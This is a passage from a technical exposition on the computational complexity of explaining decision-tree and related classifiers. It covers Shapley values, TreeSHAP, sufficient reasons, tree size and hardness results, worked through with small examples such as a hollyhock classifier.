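| 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 24/192 |

The products add up to 83/192. With 100 features, the table would have 100 rows instead of one for each of the 2^99 sets. If the features are independent but not equally likely to be 0 or 1, each factor of 1/2 becomes the probability of the value on the path.

*The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (2020) uses the same grouping, under uniform features, for a larger family of models: circuits in which the inputs of an "or" are never true together and the inputs of an "and" share no features. Decision trees and free binary decision diagrams are special cases. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) extends the result to any independent features, including those with more than two values. For one Boolean feature,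 the number of arithmetic steps in its algorithm is at most proportional to the size of the circuit times n².

### Shapley values and average predictions

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, prove that when the features are independent, computing Shapley values is as hard as computing average predictions, up to a polynomial factor, for every type of model. The average prediction is easy to compute from the Shapley values, because it equals the prediction being explained minus their sum.

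For the other direction, suppose a program can only compute average predictions, but for any feature probabilities we choose. If we raise the probability that each hollyhock feature is 1 from 1/2 to 3/4, the average prediction becomes 171/256. Multiplied by 2^4, this is 171/16, the sum of v(S) over all 16 feature sets for the plant (1,1,1,1). Other probabilities give sums that weight each v(S) according to the size of S. Five such sums give five linear equations, which we can solve for the total of v(S) at each size from 0 to 4: 5/16, 15/8, 4, 7/2 and 1. Doing the same for the function with x1 set to 1 and to 0 gives the Shapley value of x1.

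By this equivalence, Shapley values are easy to compute for linear regression, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. Logistic regression passes the same weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that the average of this probability is #P-hard to compute even when the features are uniformly distributed, so the Shapley values are #P-hard too.

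Karp and Luby's sampling method approximates the number of positive instances of a DNF formula, but Arenas and colleagues prove that, under standard complexity assumptions, no comparable method approximates the Shapley values, even if the formula has no negations and at most two features per term. For formulas without negations, it is hard even to tell which of two features has the larger value. A likely reason is that Shapley values are built from differences between averages, and subtracting one good estimate from another can give a very bad estimate of the difference.

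### When features depend on each other

The product over the path relies on the features being independent. If deciduous plants tended to have large flowers, learning x3 would change the probability of x1, and features off the path could affect the chance of reaching a leaf. Sets of the same size would then no longer fall into a few groups.

The problem can become hard even for a tree with three nodes. Van den Broeck and colleagues consider a tree that tests one feature and returns its value, under a naive Bayes distribution in which the other features are independent of each other once that feature is known. Deciding whether the tested feature's Shapley value exceeds a threshold is then NP-hard. If the distribution is instead a table of data, computing Shapley values is #P-hard. One pass over the table gives v(S) for any single set S, but there are exponentially many sets and no known way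 to group them.

Marzouk and de la Higuera (2024), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions*, prove that a tree's Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time even when the features depend on each other, provided they form a Markov chain. In a Markov chain, each feature depends directly only on the one before it. Their algorithm translates both the tree and the distribution into weighted automata, which read the features in order and multiply and add weights. It also works if each feature depends on a small number of earlier ones.

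Another option is to change the value function. The interventional version keeps the features in S and copies the others from a randomly drawn instance, ignoring any dependence between the two groups. The baseline version copies them from one fixed reference instance. The conditional and interventional versions agree when the features are independent.

The two versions can differ sharply when features are dependent. Suppose a tree returns the value of x1 and never tests a second feature, x2, which always equals x1. Each feature is 1 with probability 1/2. For the instance (1,1), the conditional version gives both features 1/4, because learning either one reveals the prediction. The interventional version gives 1/2 to x1 and 0 to x2. If x1 is a district and x2 an ethnic group, the conditional values reveal the link between them, while the interventional values reflect only what the tree uses.

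Copying values makes the baseline version easy to compute. For each positive leaf, let p be the number of features for which only the given instance fits the path, and q the number for which only the reference fits. If neither fits for some feature on the path, the leaf contributes nothing. Otherwise, the mixed instance reaches the leaf exactly when S contains all of the p features and none of the q features. The leaf then adds (p − 1)! q! / (p + q)! to the value of each of the p features and subtracts p! (q − 1)! / (p + q)! from the value of each of the q features.

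For (1,1,1,1) with reference (0,0,0,0), the first positive leaf adds 1/2 each to x1 and x2. The second adds 1/12 each to x1, x3 and x4, and subtracts 1/4 from x2. The totals are 7/12, 3/12, 1/12 and 1/12, so x1 now has 58% of the credit instead of 63%. For a table of data, the interventional values are the averages of the baseline values over its rows.

Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, extend this to hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state evolves from feature to feature and influences each one. These models include Markov chains, tables of data and naive Bayes distributions. Together with the earlier results, this gives the following picture for a single tree:

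| Distribution of the features | Conditional values | Interventional values |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Markov chain | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Table of data | #P-hard | Polynomial |
| Hidden Markov model | #P-hard | Polynomial |

### What TreeSHAP computes

The best-known program for trees is TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues published in 2020. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), its running time grows with T·L·D² for T trees with L leaves and depth D. For 500 trees with 64 leaves and depth 6, that is on the order of a million steps. TreeSHAP has an interventional version and a path-dependent one.

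The path-dependent version follows the instance's branch at tests of known features. At other tests, it averages the two branches in proportion to the training cases that took them. Van den Broeck and colleagues use six rows of data to show that the result can differ from the conditional expectation, although Lundberg and colleagues presented the two as the same. The rows are (0,0) twice, (0,1) once, (1,0) once and (1,1) twice. If we know that x2 = 0, then x1 = 0 has probability 2/3. On a tree that tests x1 first, the path-dependent version uses 1/2 instead, because half of all rows take each branch at the root.

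This error can change the ranking of the features. Let the class be 1 only for (0,0), and explain that instance:

| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree tests x1 first | 5/12 | 3/12 |
| Path-dependent, tree tests x2 first | 3/12 | 5/12 |
| Exact conditional or interventional | 4/12 | 4/12 |

The two trees compute the same function and were built from the same data, in which the two features play identical roles. The path-dependent values therefore depend partly on the tree's layout. The #P-hardness result for tables of data also means that no one can modify the algorithm to compute exact conditional values in polynomial time unless every #P problem can be solved that fast.

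Later programs are faster. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) describes an algorithm by Yu and colleagues that takes time proportional to L·D per tree, though one version of it is numerically unstable. It also writes the Shapley value as an integral. If each of the other features is known with probability t, we compute the average contribution of the feature in question and then integrate over t from 0 to 1. For x1 in (1,1,1,1), each other feature then equals 1 with probability (1 + t)/2, and the integral is

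1/2 ∫ [(1 + t)/2 + (1 − t)(1 + t)²/8] dt = 83/192.

*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) and *QuadraSHAP* (2026) evaluate such integrals numerically, at a limited number of values of t.

### Summed scores and voted classes

TreeSHAP runs quickly on boosted ensembles of hundreds of trees. The result that computing Shapley values for tree ensembles is #P-hard applies to a different output of the ensemble.

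A boosted model adds up the scores of its trees. A feature's Shapley value for a weighted sum of trees is the same weighted sum of its Shapley values for the individual trees, so TreeSHAP can explain the summed score one tree at a time. The same applies to a random forest if the output is the share of trees that vote for class 1. The predicted class, however, depends on whether the sum passes a threshold, so its Shapley values cannot in general be found by adding up those of the individual trees.

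Suppose a forest has three trees, two that return x1 and one that returns x2. For the instance (1,1), the share of positive votes is 1, and its average over uniform features is 1/2. x1 receives 1/3 of a vote share and x2 receives 1/6, which together make up the difference. But the majority always follows x1, so when the Shapley values are computed for the voted class, x1 receives 1/2 and x2 receives 0. A user who took the vote-share values as an explanation of the class would credit x2 with a third of the decision, although x2 never affects it.

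Marzouk and colleagues prove hardness for the voted class by building a forest from a formula that joins m clauses, each with at most three features, by "and". For each clause, they build a small tree that returns 1 if the clause is true and an extra feature y is 1. They then add m − 1 trees that always return 0. A majority of the 2m − 1 trees is m, so the forest returns 1 exactly when all m clause trees do, which happens when the formula is true and y = 1.

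In the baseline Shapley value of y for the all-ones instance, with all zeros as the reference, each set S of the other features corresponds to one assignment, and adding y to S changes the class exactly when that assignment satisfies the formula. The value is therefore positive if and only if the formula is satisfiable, so computing even the baseline version is NP-hard. With uniform features, the sum of the Shapley values determines the number of positive instances, so computing all the values is at least as hard as counting those instances.

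*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir et al., 2025) proves that computing Shapley values for the voted class is #P-hard even if every tree has constant size. The difficulty comes from the number of trees. Two or three trees can be merged into one by attaching a copy of each new tree to every leaf of the tree built so far, but each addition multiplies the size of the merged tree.

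Thresholds cause the same problem in additive models, which sum one function per feature. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) show in *Additive Models Explained* that if each feature has a fixed number of possible values, the Shapley values of the model's score can be computed in polynomial time, but computing those of the class obtained by thresholding the score is #P-hard.

### The dispute over irrelevant features

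Some critics reject Shapley values even when they are computed exactly. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) argues that a feature that appears in no subset-minimal sufficient reason for a decision is irrelevant to it and should receive no importance. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that exact Shapley values can violate this principle by giving irrelevant features nonzero values. They can also give relevant features a value of zero and rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one.

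The hollyhock tree gives a mild example. For (1,1,0,0), the only subset-minimal sufficient reason is {x1, x2}, but x3 and x4 each have a Shapley value of −5/192. While x2 is unknown, learning that the flowers are small makes a hollyhock less likely.

In a stronger case, a bank lends to people who have a stable job and at least one of three kinds of security. It refuses an applicant who has a stable job but no security. The only subset-minimal sufficient reason is the lack of all three kinds, so the job is irrelevant. With uniform features, the Shapley value of the job is 17/64 and that of each missing security is −15/64, so the irrelevant feature has the largest absolute value. With 20 kinds of security instead of three, the job's value would be about 0.45 and each missing security's about −0.05.

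*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree with the same pattern, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables.

One defence of the job's Shapley value is that it is positive, since a stable job counted in the applicant's favour, although not enough. *Explainability is NOT a Game* rejects this defence because the feature neither helps to fix the decision nor can change it. That is correct for the refused applicant, who would also be refused without a job. But the Shapley value measures how far learning about the job moves the average prediction, and here it moves it a great deal. The mistake is to sort features by absolute Shapley value and present the top ones as the causes of the refusal.

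A relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero, in which case the sign does not help. For example, a tree might test x1 and return x2 if x1 = 1 and x3 if x1 = 0. For (1,1,1), the sufficient reasons are {x1, x2} and {x2, x3}, so x1 is relevant, but its Shapley value is 0. Learning x1 raises the average prediction if we already know only x2, lowers it by the same amount if we already know only x3, and otherwise has no effect. A value of zero can therefore result from effects that cancel out, so it does not prove that a feature played no part.

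A feature's relevance is different from its average influence. The examples show that Shapley values are an unreliable test of relevance, but not that they fail to measure average influence.

Another response is to change the value function so that v(S) is 1 if S is a sufficient reason and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant feature then always gets 0, since adding it never makes an insufficient set sufficient, and every relevant feature gets a positive value. In the bank example, each missing security gets 1/3 and the job gets 0. In the last example, x1 and x3 get 1/6 each and x2 gets 2/3.

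Such repairs can make the scores harder to compute. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proves that for three alternative value functions, the scores are NP-hard to compute on deterministic decomposable circuits, where the usual Shapley values take polynomial time if the features are independent. For a decision tree, a program can instead find the relevant and necessary features exactly in polynomial time and report them next to the usual Shapley values.

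## Why a large or deep tree still answers quickly, and what its size costs

Each fast procedure for trees visits every node, or every pair of leaves, a limited number of times, rather than trying out combinations of features. Its running time therefore depends on the size of the tree, and a computer can quickly process a tree far too large for a person to read.

### Running time against size and depth

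A Boolean tree with L leaves has 2L − 1 nodes. The table gives rough upper bounds on the number of steps for trees over 100 features. The last column assumes a billion steps per second and 1 to 100 steps to compare two paths.

| Query | Work | 100 leaves | 10,000 leaves | 1,000,000 leaves | Time for the largest tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason, count a class, or find a counterfactual, a minimum-cardinality explanation or the farthest member of a class | One pass over the nodes | 200 | 20,000 | 2 million | 2 ms |
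| Find all mandatory values, or Shapley values against one reference instance | One step per test on each path | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million | 0.1 s |
| Find one subset-minimal sufficient reason | One pass per feature | 20,000 | 2 million | 200 million | 0.2 s |
| Find the relevant and necessary features of a decision, or all irrelevant and monotone features of the tree | Pairs of leaves | 5,000 | 50 million | 500 billion | 8 minutes to 14 hours |
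| Compare two trees of this size | Pairs of leaves, one from each tree | 10,000 | 100 million | 1 trillion | 17 minutes to 28 hours |

Only the searches over pairs of leaves become slow, starting at around 100,000 leaves. With 10,000 leaves they take at most ten seconds, but the bound on their running time is quadratic, so ten times as many leaves can take a hundred times as long.

Even then, the bound can overstate the work. A program comparing two trees can walk down both together and drop a pair of branches as soon as their conditions conflict. Two copies of the same million-leaf tree have a trillion pairs of leaves, but only a million of these pairs are compatible, because two different leaves of one tree always conflict.

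Depth matters less than size, and on Boolean features it never exceeds n. A chain of 100 tests with a leaf at each has depth 100 but only 101 leaves, while a complete tree of depth 20 has more than a million. When the running time depends on path length, as it does when a program compares two paths, depth adds a factor of at most n. On numeric features, a path can have more than n tests because it can test the same feature repeatedly. But it always has fewer tests than the tree has leaves, so the running time stays polynomial.

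### What a person can follow

A person can't read through a million leaves, but the reason for one decision may still be short. Suppose a bank's tree tests 17 features on every path, then income, past defaults and whether there is a guarantor. It has 2^20 leaves, just over a million. If the tree refuses everyone with a low income, a past default and no guarantor, then for such an applicant, a program that tries deleting the other 17 features first finds a reason of at most three features. This takes 20 passes over about two million nodes, well under a second.

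*Interpretable DNFs* (Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, 2025) distinguishes whether short explanations exist from whether they can be found efficiently. It calls a family of classifiers interpretable if, for some constant k, every decision has a sufficient reason with at most k features. Trees of depth at most k qualify because the tests on a path are always enough to determine the decision.

They also prove that if every decision of a Boolean classifier has a reason with at most k features, then at most 2k^k different reasons are enough to explain all its decisions, however many features there are. So if every decision of a million-leaf tree had a three-feature reason, 54 short rules could replace the whole tree. A tree that computes a more complicated function can still have three-feature reasons for some of its decisions, but not for all of them.

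Reading the tree itself is a different task. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can work through every step of its calculation in reasonable time. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) tests the narrower ability to predict a model's output for a given input, using logistic regressions, decision trees and neural networks. It relates people's speed and accuracy to the number of operations they must perform. For a tree, that number depends on the length of one path, which can be short even in a huge tree.

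Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, studied the effect of tree size by asking students, data-mining experts and other computer scientists 98 questions. Of the 69 people who took part, 52 answered every question. The trees sorted animals into classes such as mammals and birds, and had between 3 and 11 leaves.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
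| Classify an animal | 97.6% |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 96.0% |
| Say which values must change, must stay the same or do not matter for the animal to get a given other class | 87.7% |
| Find the unusual property of some members of a class | 72.8% |

The third task is close to a counterfactual query. Experts answered correctly 96% of the time and students 83%. A program would process the same trees in microseconds.

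The depth of the leaf people had to reach affected them most. In the classification task, placing that leaf one level deeper significantly increased the answer time in 13 of 18 comparisons and the rated difficulty in 16. But when people rated whole trees, the number of leaves was the best simple predictor of difficulty, with a correlation of 0.97, against 0.57 for depth. This is because people can ignore the rest of the tree when they follow one path, but not when they judge the whole tree. Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying their results to large trees, which they left out partly to keep the text on the screen readable.

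Layout matters as well as size. According to the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021), people in an earlier study by Huysmans and colleagues were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables than with trees or rules, and found the tables easier to use. Piltaver and colleagues point out that all the participants were business students with no experience of any of these formats.

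*Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) compares trees limited to depth 4 with trees limited to depth 20. The deeper trees were less accurate, and their explanations had well over the five to nine conditions sometimes suggested as the limit of human understanding. The comparison treats the whole path as the explanation, and removing redundant tests would shorten many of the paths.

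People don't always prefer short explanations. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) collected about 3,000 judgments and found no strong preference for simple rules, and in some domains a weak preference for longer ones. But people may find a rule plausible without being able to apply it correctly.

### Functions that have only huge trees

The running times above are measured in the size of the tree, and for some simple functions every tree is enormous. One example is the majority function, which is positive when more than half of its n features are 1. Let n be odd and let k = (n + 1)/2, the smallest number of ones that makes a majority. We can then count the leaves that any tree for this function must have:

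1. Take an instance with exactly k ones. It is positive, but turning any one of them into a zero makes it negative.
2. The instance's path must test all k of these features. If it skipped one, we could turn that feature into a zero and still reach the same positive leaf.
3. The features that the path requires to be 1 are therefore exactly the ones of the instance. Two different instances with k ones can't share a leaf, so the tree has at least C(n, k) positive leaves, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of n features.
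4. The same argument for instances with exactly k zeros gives at least C(n, k) negative leaves.

Together these are 2 · C(n, k) = C(n + 1, k) leaves. No tree for the same function has fewer, and a tree that tests the features in a fixed order and stops as soon as one value has occurred k times reaches this minimum. The minimum is 6 leaves for 3 features, 705,432 for 21, 601,080,390 for 31, and about 4 × 10^29 for 101, which is more than any computer can store.

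A single linear threshold unit computes the same function by adding up the features and comparing the sum with k. A small depth does not rule out a huge tree, since the tree with 601 million leaves has a depth of only 31.

Parity, which is positive when the number of ones is even, is worse still. Its tree over 31 features has 2^31 leaves, about 2.1 billion.

Short lists of rules can also require huge trees. Take a classifier with 100 features and ten rules, where each rule requires ten features to be 1 and no two rules share a feature. The classifier is positive if at least one rule applies. An instance with exactly one zero in each rule is negative, but changing any of these zeros to a one makes it positive. There are 10^10 such instances, and each needs its own leaf by the same argument as for majority. The smallest tree therefore has more than ten billion leaves, although every decision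 has a reason with at most ten features. Cooper and colleagues use this family of functions to show that their bound of k^k is sharp.

A learning program will not normally produce such a tree, because it stops splitting once a leaf has at most one training case. With 100,000 cases, it can build at most 100,000 leaves. If the true function is the majority of 31 features, the trained tree must misclassify some instances. The limit on leaves therefore makes the tree less accurate rather than the queries slower, and the queries still return exact answers about the tree.

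### Turning other models into trees

A forest or a neural network can be converted into a single tree, which is easier to query. If the conversion is exact, the tree gives correct answers about the original model. An exact conversion of an ensemble is sometimes called a born-again tree. But the tree can be far larger than the original. Consider a forest of 31 trees, each of which tests a different feature and returns its value. The forest has 93 nodes and computes the majority function, and any single tree that agrees with it everywhere has at least 601,080,390 leaves.

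The alternative is distillation, which trains a small tree to imitate the original model's decisions as closely as possible. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) includes a user study that asks people questions about a decision tree and other small models, and tells them that the answers "depend only on the structure of the model". Answers that a program computes from a distilled tree also depend only on that tree's structure, so they are exact for the tree but may be wrong for the original model.

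Even a tree that closely matches a model can give false explanations of it. Suppose a bank's model uses eleven binary features and approves everyone with a stable job, except those whose other ten features are all 1. A tree that tests only the job agrees with the model on 2,047 of the 2,048 instances. In the tree, a stable job is a sufficient reason for approval and the other ten features are irrelevant, but neither is true of the bank's model. If one of those ten features is a protected attribute, a bias check on the tree would miss the model's use of it.

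Some answers from a copy are easier to verify than others. We can check that a proposed counterfactual changes the decision by running the original model on it once, though this doesn't show that it is the nearest one. To check a sufficient reason, we have to establish that no completion changes the original model's decision, which is the kind of question the conversion was meant to make easy.

### Smaller representations that keep the queries

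Much of a tree's size comes from repetition. After a few tests in the majority tree, only the number of ones and the number of zeros seen so far matter, yet the tree has a separate subtree for every order in which they can occur. A binary decision diagram can merge these subtrees. For 31 features, it needs 256 tests, one for each combination of 0 to 15 ones and 0 to 15 zeros. The diagram for parity has 61 tests, and the one for the ten rules has 100. All three diagrams have two leaves.

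The procedures that compute one value per node also work on these diagrams. A program counts the positive instances of the majority function by computing 256 averages, although the diagram has 601,080,390 paths.

The searches over pairs of leaves are harder to extend to diagrams. In a free diagram, where different paths may test the features in different orders, monotonicity cannot be checked in polynomial time unless P = NP. Placing two free diagrams below a new test of x, the first for x = 0 and the second for x = 1, gives a combined diagram that is monotone in x exactly when the first diagram entails the second. Darwiche and Marquis showed that testing this entailment is intractable for free diagrams under the same assumption.

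If every path tests the features in the same order, a program can instead go through the two restricted diagrams together and visit each pair of nodes only once. All nine queries are then tractable. The drawback is that one order has to work for the whole function, and a bad order can make the diagram exponentially larger.

Darwiche explains how a program can build such a diagram from a naive Bayes classifier without first building the tree. His example predicts pregnancy from three medical tests and gives a positive decision if the probability of pregnancy is at least 0.90. The probability is 0.948 if the first test is positive and the second negative, and 0.924 if those results are reversed. The third test leads to the same decisions in both cases, so the program can use one node for both and explore what follows it only once.

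The deterministic decomposable circuits used for Shapley values can be smaller still, because they also allow "and" nodes. A program can handle the inputs of such a node separately. It multiplies their shares to count positive instances and adds their distances to find the nearest positive instance. At an "or" node, it adds the shares and takes the smallest distance.

Audemard and colleagues worked out in 2020 which queries different circuits support. Their circuits may include extra variables for the classes and for intermediate results. Each row of the table adds a condition to the rows above it:

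| Circuit | Condition | Queries guaranteed to be tractable |
|---|---|---|
| DNNF (decomposable negation normal form) | Inputs of an "and" share no variables | Five: listing minimum-cardinality explanations, counterfactuals and instances; mandatory features; distance from a prototype |
| d-DNNF (deterministic DNNF) | Inputs of an "or" are never true together | Six: also counting instances |
| Decision-DNNF | Every "or" is a test of one variable | Seven: also finding a subset-minimal sufficient reason |
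| Structured Decision-DNNF | All "and" nodes divide the variables according to one fixed hierarchy | All nine: also irrelevant and monotone features |

A user who only needs counterfactuals can therefore choose a more compact circuit than an auditor who has to check for bias.

Finding a counterfactual takes polynomial time on every type of circuit in the table but is NP-hard on random forests. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time program can convert every random forest into one of these circuits. Audemard and colleagues leave open how large the compiled circuits can become for particular types of classifier.

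Darwiche describes a method that builds a decision diagram for a single threshold unit with integer weights in time proportional to n · W, where n is the number of features and W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. For the majority of 31 features, W is 47 and n · W is 1,457. But if the weights have ten digits each, W is in the billions, even though the weights can be written in a few lines.

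## Questions that are hard even for a single tree

For some questions about a tree, nobody knows how to avoid trying out combinations of features, which the fast procedures never have to do. The best-known example is finding a minimum sufficient reason, meaning one with the fewest features. Deletion finds a reason from which no feature can be dropped, but a different reason may have fewer features.

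### Why the smallest reason is hard to find

The yes/no version of the problem is to decide whether a decision has a sufficient reason with at most k features. This problem is in NP, because a program can check any proposed set by restricting the tree. Barceló and colleagues prove that it is also NP-hard, and therefore NP-complete, by turning a known hard problem about graphs into a question about a tree.

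The graph problem concerns vertices joined by arrows that never form a cycle. A dominating set is a set of vertices such that every vertex outside it has an arrow coming in from a vertex inside it. For example, consider a graph with four vertices and the arrows v1→v2, v1→v3, v2→v4 and v3→v4. Every dominating set contains v1, because v1 has no incoming arrow. Since v1 has arrows to v2 and v3 but not to v4, the set must also contain v2, v3 or v4, so the smallest dominating sets have two vertices.

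The tree has one feature per vertex:

1. Order the vertices so that every arrow runs from an earlier vertex to a later one.
2. Test them in a chain, from last to first, for as long as the value is 1. If all values are 1, the class is 1.
3. If a vertex has the value 0, leave the chain and test the vertices with arrows into it. The class is 1 if any of them is 1, and 0 otherwise.

For the example, this gives:

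```
v4
├─ 1: v3
│     ├─ 1: v2
│     │     ├─ 1: v1
│     │     │     ├─ 1: class 1
│     │     │     └─ 0: class 0
│     │     └─ 0: v1
│     │           ├─ 1: class 1
│     │           └─ 0: class 0
│     └─ 0: v1
│           ├─ 1: class 1
│           └─ 0: class 0
└─ 0: v2
      ├─ 1: class 1
      └─ 0: v3
            ├─ 1: class 1
            └─ 0: class 0
```

No path tests a vertex twice, because a path that leaves the chain at some vertex has tested only that vertex and later ones, and the arrows into that vertex come from earlier ones.

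The instance to explain has the value 1 everywhere. As before, a sufficient reason must contain, for each negative leaf, at least one feature on which the instance disagrees with the leaf's path. There is one negative leaf per vertex, and the collections of such features are {v1}, {v1, v2}, {v1, v3} and {v2, v3, v4}. Each consists of a vertex and the vertices with arrows into it, so the sufficient reasons are exactly the dominating sets. The tree has only one test per vertex and one per arrow, so a fast program for finding smallest sufficient reasons would also find smallest dominating sets quickly, which is impossible unless P = NP.

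For monotone trees, a minimum-cardinality explanation gives a smallest reason in polynomial time. This is consistent with the result because the tree above is not monotone. It returns class 1 when only v2 is 1, but class 0 when only v2 and v4 are 1.

A small change to the construction encodes any hitting-set problem. We give each set its own extra feature and put these features in the chain. If a set's extra feature is 0, the tree tests the members of the set. The collections are then the original sets, each with one extra feature added. We can replace any extra feature in a reason with a member of the same set without making the reason longer, so the smallest reason is the same size as the smallest hitting set.

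### Approximations and solvers

The simple greedy method for approximating hitting sets also approximates the smallest reason. It repeatedly picks the feature that occurs in the most collections not yet hit. With m opposing leaves, the result is at most 1 + ln m times as large as the smallest reason, or about eight times for 1,000 leaves. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a substantially better factor for hitting sets in general, and the construction with extra features extends this limit to trees.

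Deletion has no such guarantee. Suppose a classifier is positive if *a* is 1 or if *b1* to *b99* are all 1, and its tree tests *a* first and then the others in turn. For the instance with all ones, every collection consists of *a* and one other feature, so the greedy method picks *a* and stops. Deletion finds the same reason if it tries to remove *a* last, but if it tries to remove *a* first, it returns the other 99 features.

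To find a smallest reason exactly, Audemard and colleagues use a solver for partial MaxSAT, a version of satisfiability in which the solver must meet all the hard conditions and as many of the soft ones as possible. There is one hard condition per opposing leaf, to fix at least one feature in its collection, and one soft condition per feature, to leave it open. For the hollyhock (1,1,1,1), the hard conditions are to fix x1, to fix x2 or x3, and to fix x2 or x4. The solver can leave at most two features open, x3 and x4, so the smallest reason is {x1, x2}.

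After finding one smallest reason, the program can find the others by forbidding each one already found and running the solver again for reasons of the same size until none are left. The median time to list all the smallest reasons for an instance exceeded one second on only two of 90 data sets, where the trees had about 13,000 and 6,700 nodes. These medians exclude 24 instances, from three other data sets, that reached the limit of 10,000 reasons.

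Instances usually had few smallest reasons. The median was two per instance for the recidivism data, despite thousands of subset-minimal reasons. For trees that distinguish threes from eights, it was 32, compared with almost 15 million subset-minimal reasons. NP-hardness has therefore not been much of an obstacle on trained trees of this size, although other trees may be harder.

### When the reason is short

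A user who wants an explanation of at most five features can have a program test every set of that size. The table shows how long this takes for a tree with 100 features and 1,000 leaves, at a billion steps per second:

| Features in the reason | Sets to test | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 161,700 | 0.3 seconds |
| 5 | 75 million | 2.5 minutes |
| 10 | 17 trillion | 1 year |

There are roughly n^k sets of size k, so the time is polynomial for each fixed k, but the exponent grows with k. In parameterised complexity, a problem is in XP if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time for each fixed k, with an exponent that may grow with k. Fixed-parameter tractability is a stronger property that requires an algorithm taking time f(k) · n^c, where c is the same for every k. The factor f(k) may be huge, but it does not depend on the size of the input.

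Barceló and colleagues illustrate the difference with two NP-complete graph problems. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that touches every edge, and an algorithm can find one with k vertices in time proportional to 2^k times the size of the graph. A clique is a set of vertices all joined to each other, and most researchers believe that finding one with k vertices is not fixed-parameter tractable. A problem is W[1]-hard if a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would also give one for finding cliques.

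Ordyniak and colleagues prove that finding a smallest sufficient reason on a tree is W[1]-hard when the parameter is the size k of the reason, although the problem can be solved in polynomial time for each fixed k. The hardness follows from the construction with extra features, which keeps k unchanged, because finding a hitting set of size k is itself W[1]-hard.

Adding the depth of the tree as a second parameter removes the difficulty. A program can search as follows:

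1. Restrict the tree to the features fixed so far and look for an opposing leaf. If there is none, the fixed features are a sufficient reason.
2. Otherwise, at least one feature from that leaf's collection must be in the reason. Try each of them in turn and go back to step 1, giving up on a branch once it has fixed k features without success.

A path in a tree of depth h has at most h tests, so each step of the search has at most h choices, and finding a reason of k features takes roughly h^k passes over the tree. For a tree of depth 6 and a reason of five features, that is fewer than 10,000 passes, regardless of how many features the data has. The method works best on shallow trees, since at depth 60 the same bound exceeds 700 million passes.

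### What the refuted hypothesis changes

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 affects some hardness results for trees more than others. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the running time of the new algorithm. For formulas with n variables and clauses of any fixed length, it is a polynomial times 2^(c · n log log n / √(log n)), where c is a constant.

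This exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. With base-2 logarithms and the constant omitted, it is about 0.97n for a million variables and 0.66n for 2^100 variables. The algorithm is therefore far from polynomial and doesn't change the implications of the NP-hardness of finding smallest reasons.

The parameterised results are weakened more. As Computational Complexity explains, the hypothesis implied that no algorithm finds a clique of k vertices in time f(k) · n^o(k), where o(k) stands for an exponent that grows more slowly than k, so trying every set of k vertices was close to the best possible method. The hypothesis also implied the same kind of bound for hitting sets, and so for smallest reasons on trees. No known method breaks these bounds, but the argument that none exists no longer holds.

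The hypothesis also implied that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable, because a fixed exponent c is far below the bound for cliques. The hypothesis is false, but that does not produce a fixed-parameter algorithm for cliques, and there may still be none. The main evidence that none exists is now that many attempts to find one have failed. This evidence is weaker than it used to be, because the hypothesis had rested on a similar record of failure.

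### Reasons that hold with high probability

Even the smallest reason can be too long to be useful. In Audemard and colleagues' tests, one instance had no reason with fewer than 99 features. One remedy is to accept a few exceptions. A probabilistic sufficient reason is a set of features that, when fixed to their values in the instance, keep the class the same with probability at least δ, a threshold the user chooses. Each of the other features is set to 0 or 1 with equal probability. When δ = 1, this is an ordinary sufficient reason.

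For the hollyhock (1,1,1,1), fixing deciduous foliage alone gives class 1 with probability 5/8, so one feature is enough for δ = 0.6. Fixing large flowers as well raises the probability to 3/4, and fixing leaf shape instead of large flowers raises it to 1.

The threshold δ must be higher than the overall share of the class, or the explanation is empty. If 95% of all instances are refusals and δ is 0.9, an explanation that fixes no features meets the threshold for every refusal.

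Checking a proposed set is easy on a tree, because counting the completions of each class gives the probability, but finding a good set is hard. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues prove in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) that finding a smallest probabilistic reason is NP-hard for every fixed δ above 0. Even finding a subset-minimal one, which is easy for ordinary reasons, is NP-hard when δ is part of the input. Izza and colleagues had conjectured the second result.

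### Why deletion fails

With probabilistic reasons, unlike ordinary ones, removing features from a set that is not sufficient can make it sufficient, because fixing a feature sometimes makes the instance's class less likely. For example, the plant (0,1,1,1) is one of the 11 plants, out of 16 possible, that are not hollyhocks. If we fix its large flowers, the share of non-hollyhocks falls to 5 of 8, since large flowers count in favour of a hollyhock.

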